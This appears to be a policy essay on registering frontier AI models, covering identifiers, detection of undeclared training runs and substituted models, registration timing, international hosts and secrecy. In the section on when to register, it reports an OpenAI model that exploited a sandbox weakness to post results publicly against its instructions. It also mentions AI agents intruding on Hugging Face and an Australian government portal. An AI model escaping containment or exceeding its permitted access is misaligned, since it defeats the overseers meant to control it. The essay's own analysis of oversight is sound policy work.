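If someone finds a fault in number 1, a search for its descendants gives numbers 2 to 6, and a search of the last column adds Mini as a possible case. Officials can count pretraining runs by counting the entries with a random start, of which there are two. If the register also had fields for names and compute, they could work out the other totals. People with different purposes could therefore use the same register without first agreeing on what a model is.

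These fields are a real improvement, but they don't settle whether two versions count as the same model. Clinic's entry shows that it descends from number 1 and has had 10²⁴ FLOP of further training, but not whether a test of number 1 is still valid for Clinic. That depends on how the training changed the model's behaviour, which can only be found out by testing Clinic. A long list of ancestors could even mislead a buyer who took a well-tested model as evidence that a model derived from it was safe.

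The register must also decide when to issue a number. The most practical rule is probably to number each file of weights that leaves the development team, whether for outside testing, for use by customers or staff, or for transfer to another company. In the example, this rule gives six numbers, or seven if an outside institute tests the pretrained model. The five older checkpoints need none unless the company gives them to somebody. Weekly updates would add about 52 numbers per product each year. That is too many for a clerk who reads each application, but software could issue them automatically, and one full entry per pretraining run could hold the information that stays the same.

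Even this rule would fail under continual learning. If a model's weights changed with every conversation, its developer could number a saved copy, but soon no customer would be using that copy. If each customer's copy also learned separately, the copies would become different models. A register could still record their common ancestor and the company responsible, but anyone investigating an accident would need a saved copy of the individual instance.

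## How a register would learn of undeclared training runs and false entries

A register's operator learns of a model only if somebody applies for a number, whatever rule decides which models get one. Telephone networks depend much less on honesty, because they process a number every time somebody makes a call or switches on a phone. A training run needs chips, electricity, data and software, but the companies that supply them don't normally ask for a registration number. An undeclared run therefore causes no error message, and a false entry looks the same as a true one.

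To find an undeclared training run or a false entry, somebody has to compare the register with a second record. That record could be a cloud company's account of who rented its chips, a count of the chips themselves, or a sample of the answers a model gives its customers.

### What cloud companies can see

Many frontier developers rent their chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies vet their largest customers as banks do. A cloud company would find out who ultimately controls the customer, then watch for purchases too large for the project the customer described, or for usage that looks like training when the customer had said it was only running a finished model. It would report high-risk customers to the government and share information about evasion with other cloud companies.

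*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) assessed which of these checks cloud companies could carry out with the tools they had.

| Task | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and their usage | Yes, cloud companies already do |
| Confirm who a large customer is | Probably |
| Recognise large-scale pretraining | Probably |
| Estimate how many operations a large job used | Yes |
| Check what data or code a customer used | Not without looking at it |
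| Cut off a customer | Yes |
| Cut off a particular model | Not without looking at the customer's code or data |

These are researchers' judgements, not the results of a trial. Training has probably become harder to recognise since then. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls over the day. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, so from outside the training looks partly like ordinary use.

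The most useful suggestion for a register is that a cloud company, before providing enough computing power for a run above the threshold, should ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. The proof could be the run's identifier, so Example AI would have to show TR00031119 to get its chips. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to the telephone network, where a caller has to dial a number to get a line. It works only if the developer can get an identifier before training starts.

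A cloud company's bills could also expose false entries. Suppose Example AI declares 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its first run instead of the true 1.02 × 10²⁶. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run takes about 71 million chip-hours, while the declared figure would need only 50 million. An official who saw the bill could ask about the other 21 million. Example AI might reply that its chips had achieved only 28% of their peak speed, which would make the bill consistent with the declared figure. The official would need the training logs to check this, so bills are better at exposing large understatements than small ones near a threshold.

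A developer could split its work among several cloud companies, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that they all report in the same format and that someone combine the reports. It also recommends applying the rules to technology companies that train models in their own data centres. Such a company would be checking on itself, so an outsider would have to check its records.

#### The American rule of November 2026

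In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that makes suppliers of advanced chips ask who uses them. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other listed countries from renting large amounts of computing power in third countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for such a company. The rule also covers customers who train models on a listed company's behalf.

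The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A cluster that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and about five months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The rule therefore applies to customers well below the size relevant to a frontier register.

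Katten advises that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law will presume that its supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. A register could similarly treat any very large job that the customer won't explain as a possible undeclared run.

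The rule doesn't require anyone to report an American company's training run in Texas, and it is too new to have produced results. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to give it the power to control such sales. A government that wanted cloud companies to check for registered runs would be wise to pass a law that clearly requires it.

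### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Chips are much easier to count than models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a register that would list every advanced AI chip by a unique identifier and record each change of owner, with random audits. Only a few companies can make these chips, and Belfield thought governments would need to watch only the five to ten largest developers. To encourage developers to cooperate, governments could also limit access to the chips to those that report their training runs.

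Chip records would give officials an upper limit on how much training a company could have done. Suppose Example AI owns a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. Over a year, the cluster performs about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations. If the company registers only the two runs behind Model 4, which took 1.22 × 10²⁶ operations, those runs account for less than a tenth of the total. The company may have used the rest for experiments and for answering customers, but it would be enough to train nine more models of the same size.

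To narrow that gap, officials would need to know how the company used its chips. Belfield suggests that auditors receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. He also describes a proposal by Shavit to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run, though a late response is only a reason to investigate further. The auditor learns nothing else about the computation, which protects trade secrets.

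Inspectors could eventually visit the data centres, check that nobody had tampered with the chips, and compare their findings with the usage reports. Belfield proposes adopting this plan gradually and has no results from the field. He says it depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous, concentrated computing power. If developers found far more efficient methods, or could spread a run over many small sites, officials would learn much less from counting chips.

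From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor will assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, and the company must publish a redacted report. An auditor who examines the company's spending might find an undeclared training run, but the article mentions no duty to search for one.

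### Refusing unregistered models

McKernon and colleagues' 2024 proposal would rely mostly on customers to detect unregistered models. A business that used a frontier model would have to check that the developer had registered it, as an American pharmacy has to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The registry would publish a searchable list and issue digital certificates that software could check, as browsers check websites' certificates. Businesses could be fined for using an unregistered model, but fines would start six to twelve months after the register opened, to give companies time to learn the rules. Prosecuting individual members of the public would not be worthwhile.

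Relying on customers for most of the checking would take far fewer inspectors than monitoring data centres. Large buyers could also require the developer to guarantee in the contract that its model was registered or didn't need to be. China already does something similar by requiring an app built on another company's model to display that model's filing number.

The guarantee matters because many models would be exempt, and a hospital can't find out how much compute a supplier's model took to train. An honest hospital could use an unregistered frontier model if the supplier falsely said it was below the threshold. The method also misses models that have no buyers to ask for the number, such as one a developer uses only to write its own software or to train the next model.

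Finally, the buyer checks a name. If the supplier gives a genuine registration number and then serves different weights, the lookup still succeeds.

### Testing what a company serves

Some companies serve the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. Among other checks, it compared three resellers' answers with those from the official models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed measurably from the real ones on mathematics and science questions.

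Differences can also be accidental. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. They also report that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model called other programs.

The comparison in *Real Money, Fake Models* uses a method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects one batch of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the batches differ by more than chance would explain. The tester needs batches because a model can answer the same question in many ways.

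A dishonest provider can make a substitute model harder to detect by using it for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore argues that a test must still work in that case, and that its questions should look like ordinary traffic so the provider can't give the tester special treatment.

#### How well the newest test works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test for mixtures in October 2026. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. For each answer, the auditor's copy of the model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. An unlikely word counts as surprising. The answer's score is then:

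score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If an answer's expected surprise under the model were 40 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual surprise were 58, it would score 3.6. The test counts the answers that score above 3.

Honest providers often adjust the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more or less often. This shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the outliers. It compares the count with a limit based on many legitimate settings. For one model, with short answers, the limit was seven in 200.

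Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% at the 26 ordinary services they treated as honest, and it was below 1% at most of them. The next table shows how often the test would catch a provider that claimed to serve the Qwen model but answered a tenth of 200 requests with something else.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
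|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

At the same substitution rate and number of requests, adapted versions of the two older tests detected no substitutions when configured to tolerate the same range of honest settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes on one chip.

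The results are promising, but they come from the test's own developers, who built the cheating cases by mixing genuine answers from different models. The test also did worst at telling closely related models apart, which matters most to a register. When a developer updates Model 4, the old and new versions are closely related, and the regulator wants to know which one the hospital had. With long answers from the developer's platform, the test detected the previous release at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. Updates should be easier to detect in one respect, because an update normally replaces the model for every request rather than a tenth of them.

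An honest service can also fail the test. One service openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although this was not evidence that it had different weights. A regulator could open an inquiry after such a result but should not impose a fine because of it.

#### Closed weights and cooperative providers

Frontier developers mostly keep their weights secret, so an outside auditor couldn't run this test on their models. The authority would need either a copy of the weights, which could be a target for theft, or supervised access at the developer's premises. The older test compares two batches of answers, so it can be run without the weights. An institute that tested Model 4 before release could keep the model's answers, send the same questions to the public service later and look for a difference. This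 might reveal a major replacement, but a change in the service's settings could also produce a difference.

Checking is much easier when the provider cooperates. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and verifier share a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in generating text, so the verifier can predict more than 98% of the tokens exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. It works despite slight differences in rounding errors from an honest provider's chips, but small deviations are harder to detect when the provider and verifier use different hardware.

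In principle, a provider could prove cryptographically, without revealing the weights, that it had used the right model. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a model with 13 billion weights, preparing and proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

A successful match, like a hash, shows nothing about who trained the model or how much compute they used.

### What a register can do without inspectors

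A registration authority with only the powers in ISO's or ITU's rules could still find some problems by reading its own entries and the news.

| Question | What the register can do alone | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Has a company launched a model without registering it? | Compare announced models with its list | The compute figure, if the company says the model is exempt |
| Is anyone training a model in secret? | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Cloud records, chip records or inspections |
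| Is the compute figure true? | Check the arithmetic | Bills and training logs |
| Does a service use the registered weights? | Test openly available models | Weights, stored answers or cooperation for closed ones |

A standards body could make inspections a condition of registration. This would help to verify the entries of companies that apply, but it would not bind those that don't. Only a law can force a cloud company to disclose its customers' usage, or an unwilling developer to open its data centre to inspectors.

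Employees are another source, since many of them would know about a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026). That protection might not cover an employee who reports an undeclared run, because a missing entry isn't in itself a catastrophic risk. A law that created a register could extend the protection to people who report missing or false entries.

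The Paypers reports that New York launched an independent centre at Binghamton University, alongside its portal for registering companies, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks. The centre could perhaps test served models, but The Paypers mentions no power to demand weights or inspect a data centre.

### When to register

Even an honest developer needs to know when to register. It could register a run when training starts, a model when employees first use it, or a product when customers can buy it. The choice would have made a large difference in July 2026.

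On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed problems with a model that only the company's own staff could use. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During one evaluation, its instructions were to post its results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries in the same competition built on its method. After this and other failures, OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

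The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents described earlier also came to light that month, and at least one of the Anthropic models was unreleased.

| Incident | Register at release | Register at internal use | Register at start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No entry | Entry | Entry |
| Agents at Hugging Face | Entry only if their model was already on sale | Depends on whether tests count as use | Entry |
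| Anthropic's unreleased model | No entry | Depends on whether tests count as use | Entry |

The last column assumes that each model came from a run above the threshold, and that the developer complied.

An entry would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI writes that its existing evaluations had missed the long-running model's behaviour, so an entry filed before staff used the model would probably have contained reassuring test results. An update after the pause would have been more useful, because officials could have learned from it that a model with these problems existed and, when OpenAI later released a product, whether it descended from that model. The public account doesn't name the model, so an outsider can't trace it.

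At Hugging Face, a register alone couldn't have told the victims who was attacking them, because an intruding agent has no reason to present its registration number. Once OpenAI had accepted responsibility, the number could have shown whether customers were using the same weights as the intruding agent. It could do the same for Anthropic's unreleased model if the company later sold it.

After the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and in November announced plans for a new regulator, independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm's list of proposed duties doesn't include a register. Putting notification first is sensible, since a government needs to hear about an intrusion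 before it needs the model's registry number. But an incident notice that identified the model would let the regulator check whether anyone had already evaluated it.

The US federal scheme begins too late for such cases. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. A model that stays inside the company, or that causes trouble months before release, does not ever have to enter this process.

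California's law already attaches duties to all three moments. As the National Law Review alert explains, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. If it is large, it must then send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. When it deploys the model, it must publish a report. A register could follow the same sequence:

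1. Before training starts, the developer files the run's planned dates and compute and gets a number to show its cloud company.
2. Before anyone gives the model tools or access to a network, even for a test, the developer adds a hash of the weights and the results so far.
3. Before release, it adds the product name and the full test results.

If the second step referred only to "internal use", a developer could argue that an evaluation didn't count, and the step would not cover the Hugging Face agents or Anthropic's unreleased model.

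The main drawback of registering at the start is that officials would receive entries for runs that the developer later abandons or changes. There shouldn't be many. Belfield estimated in 2024 that each leading company would carry out only one or two frontier training runs a year, so ten companies would file at most 20 entries a year. Large rounds of further training would add more, but a developer could file a short form for each and mark it "abandoned" if nothing came of it.

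The first step would still miss small rounds of further training, like the one that made Clinic. The second step would catch the resulting models if the rule covered every model descended from a registered one, but officials would depend on developers to admit which models those were.

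## Who could run an international register, and who could read it

A rule about when to register binds only the developers that some government can enforce it against, and a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in fifty. For regulators in different countries to recognise the same model in each other's reports, somebody has to run an international register, or at least an international numbering scheme. There are four plausible hosts.

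| Host | Who belongs | When it could start | What it could compel | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority appointed under ISO or ITU rules | Nearly every country, including China and the United States | After several years | Nothing | Applicants |
| Network of national regulators with a shared format | Countries that choose to join | Within months, for registers that already exist | Whatever each country's law allows | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers |
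| Treaty agency | States that ratify the treaty | After years or decades | Inspections and limits on chips, if the treaty provides for them | Member states |
| Industry-funded body | Frontier developers, American ones first | Within months, according to its main proponent | Nothing at first, later access to the American market | Mostly developers |

### Comparing the hosts

ITU's rules for such an authority, A.19, can't be approved before February 2027. A study group would then have to write a governing text, including a definition of a frontier model. If that took two years, the authority would issue its first number in 2029 at the earliest. ISO's rules are already in force, but a project under them can take up to 36 months.

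Regulators could move faster if they copied the telephone system, giving each country a prefix and letting its national regulator assign the numbers that follow. China could put its prefix in front of the filing numbers it already issues. But a developer that sells one model in ten countries might receive ten numbers, so the regulators would need a rule for which of them assigns the number. For instance, the regulator in the developer's home country could assign it and the others could cite it. If the home country had no register, the first regulator to receive a filing could assign the number. The regulators would also have to agree on what counts as a model, since a Chinese filing covers a service and its model, which may not correspond to one set of weights. A short standard of the kind described earlier could set both the number format and the definition of a model.

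McKernon and colleagues want national registers that follow common international standards, so that governments can share information quickly when something goes wrong. Government AI safety institutes already have a network. In 2024, Belfield counted ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members, and China was not among them. The institutes mostly test models, and the British one, for example, could only ask developers to share data voluntarily. The network has some technical staff and working relationships, but most of its members couldn't require anyone to register.

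Belfield's own, more ambitious proposal is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would similarly share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and monitor whether countries comply with them. It could grow out of the network of institutes, first through joint work on evaluations and safeguards, and eventually through trial inspections of data centres.

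The agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, so registers of models could stay national. A second treaty would bar countries without a certificate from importing advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is more practical than it sounds because so few companies are involved. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the sensitive items covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

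The threat of withholding chips is probably weakest against China, where it matters most. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Even so, the United States now restricts chips to keep its lead, and a government has little reason to admit inspectors if it expects to be refused the best chips either way. Belfield himself expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

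#### The industry's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal regulator. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power for tests.

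At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

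Hassabis doesn't mention a register or identifiers, but the body would need a list of frontier models to apply its own rules. If it also numbered each version it received, it would have most of a register. He would define the frontier by scores on benchmarks that the body would update regularly, instead of by training compute. This would solve several problems with compute thresholds, such as small models that outperform large ones. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so a planned training run could never qualify, and the body would learn of most models only in the last month before release.

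Hassabis hoped the body could be working within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division endorsed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The disagreement is partly about whether companies should fund their own oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 governments to accept a related offer from AI executives only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them.

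An industry body could be a good host for a register of American models but a poor host for an international one. A Chinese developer would have to hand an unreleased model to an organisation that tests for national security risks alongside American federal agencies and national laboratories. The Chinese government would be unlikely to allow this. Exclusion from the American market is also a weak threat to a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Other governments would be joining a scheme whose definitions and tests Americans had already settled, although Hassabis calls his plan a starting point for shared international standards.

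### Would ITU put governments in charge?

The usual worry about ITU is that every government has a say, including those that developers trust least. China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, also disagree about the UN's role in AI. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry said that China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Because ITU is a UN agency, its register of American models would be an easy target for the same criticism.

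An authority appointed under A.19 would have much less power than the speech suggests. It couldn't forbid a training run or take a model off the market, and it needn't be part of any government. Governments could still argue for years about the definition of a frontier model; objections from four countries were enough to postpone a revision of the telephone numbering plan. Governments might also see confidential data, because ITU's study group takes part in appeals, and a dispute over one entry could put a developer's figures in front of delegates from a rival country. Both risks are smaller at ISO, because some of its members are private associations and its committees must stay out of appeals.

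The objection about speed is harder to answer, at least for thresholds. It matters much less for the format of an identification number, which needn't change for decades.

Those who would accept the delay reply that a register without China or the United States would cover too few models. In the week that Hassabis's plan was gaining support, Fortune reported on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had startled the industry. An American-only register would have included it only if Moonshot chose to apply, while most of the models that Western hospitals use would be missing from a Chinese-only register.

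The EU's AI Act offers a way around part of this problem. It applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, so American and Chinese developers who sell there have to notify the Commission of their largest models. If the Commission gave each of those models a number, other regulators could use it without a treaty or anyone's permission. The numbers would cover a good share of the products that people outside China use, but not models that a developer keeps for its own staff or sells only outside the EU. Those include some that officials would most like to know about, and registering them would depend on the government of the country where the training happens.

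### What a register could keep secret

A.19 defines registration as making an assignment available to interested parties. That suits fonts and telephone codes, but the details of a planned training run are far more sensitive. The specimen entry for Example AI's first run gives its dates, the amount of data and the compute. From these, a rival could estimate when the company would launch its next product and how large it would be, and might cut short its own safety tests to launch first. An entry that named the data centre would also help a thief or saboteur.

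McKernon and colleagues wanted almost everything in the register kept confidential. Only approved officials would have access, and the public could check only whether a given developer had registered a given model. They wanted to protect trade secrets, and they were concerned that criminals could use test results to learn what a model was capable of and where its safeguards were weak. They also argued that a closed register would be quicker to set up, because the companies would resist it less and officials would have fewer legal disputes about what they could publish.

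They cite several registers that divide their contents this way. The American drug regulator publishes the names of the drugs it has approved but keeps proprietary details such as clinical trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified and labelled but not its full composition or how the company makes it. The IAEA's database of nuclear material is mostly restricted to authorised staff and member states. A treaty agency for AI might well copy the IAEA's rule. Developers would object to this, as they would at ITU, because the member states would include their rivals' governments.

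Secrecy makes a register's mistakes harder to catch. Company identifiers are accurate partly because outsiders spot errors in the public record, but nobody outside the register can challenge a sealed field. Rivals who can't see one another's plans may also overestimate one another's progress.

#### Public numbers and sealed contents

The simplest compromise is to publish the number and keep the rest confidential. This works well for a model about to go on sale, since the public will soon know about it anyway. For a training run, even the applicant's name would be new information to the public. The register could withhold the name until the model is released, confirming it only to someone who already had the number, such as the cloud company that the developer had asked for chips.

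The run numbers must not reveal anything either. In the specimen register, the last two digits are check digits, so run TR00031119 is number 311 and run TR00034708 is number 347. Anyone who saw both would know that 35 other large runs had been registered between them. The authority can avoid this by assigning numbers in random order.

#### Delayed publication

The register could also publish the contents later, as patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The day of release would be a natural date for a commercial model, but a developer may never release a model that it uses internally, like the one that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox during an evaluation. The rule therefore needs a fixed limit, perhaps two years after the run ends, whether or not the model has been released. By then competitors would probably have little use for the size of a training run, but historians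 studying an accident would still want it.

#### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets a developer fix the contents of an entry without showing them to anyone. The developer hashes the entry together with a long random number and publishes the hash. When it later reveals the entry and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the entry hasn't changed.

The random number is essential because most entries would be easy to guess without it. A compute figure with three significant digits has only 1,800 possible values between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Pairing each value with every possible starting date in a year gives 657,000 entries, and a laptop could hash them all in about a second to find the match.

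Cryptographic commitments would suit an international host that governments don't fully trust. The host could store only registration numbers and hashes, so a spy who broke in would find nothing worth stealing, and the developer's own regulator could hold the contents. Each number would need exactly one commitment. Otherwise a developer could commit to both a true and a false compute figure and later open whichever was more convenient. The law would also have to require the developer to open the commitment when a regulator or court asked. Even then, the hash would prove only that the developer hadn't changed the record since committing to it, and the record could have been false from the start.

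Here is how these methods might work together for a training run.

| Reader | During the run | After release or the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Number and hash | Developer, product name, dates and related entries |
| The developer's cloud company | Whether the number is valid and belongs to this customer | The same as the public |
| The developer's own regulator | The whole entry | The whole entry |
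| Regulators in other countries | Number and hash, with more on request after an incident | The public fields, with more on request |
| The international host | Number and hash | The public fields |

The choice of host matters less under this arrangement, because a standards body could keep the public column without learning anything that China or the United States would want to hide from the other. Governments would find it harder to agree on requests made after an incident, because each would have to decide case by case whether to open a domestic company's file to a foreign regulator.

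### Where governments stand in late 2026

No group of governments has agreed to run a shared register of models, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, they set up regular talks and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calling them the "AI Dialogue". The next round was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

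A few days after the visit, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of these measures is a register, though an auditor will need some way to identify the models it audited.

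On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue with China would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. At the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control.

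The results of the meeting are vague. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) has the fullest account). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

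The incident channel is the most likely of these projects to need a model identifier. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be one trigger for a warning. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. California already requires such reports and New York will from January 2027, but under both laws the companies report to the state. Triolo also expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

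A sealed number would let one government identify a model to another without revealing who made it or how large it was. Suppose the United States warned China that an American agent had escaped and might be on Chinese networks, and gave only the number of the model it ran on. If a second warning three weeks later gave the same number, Chinese officials would know that the same weights had escaped twice and could ask what the developer had done in between.
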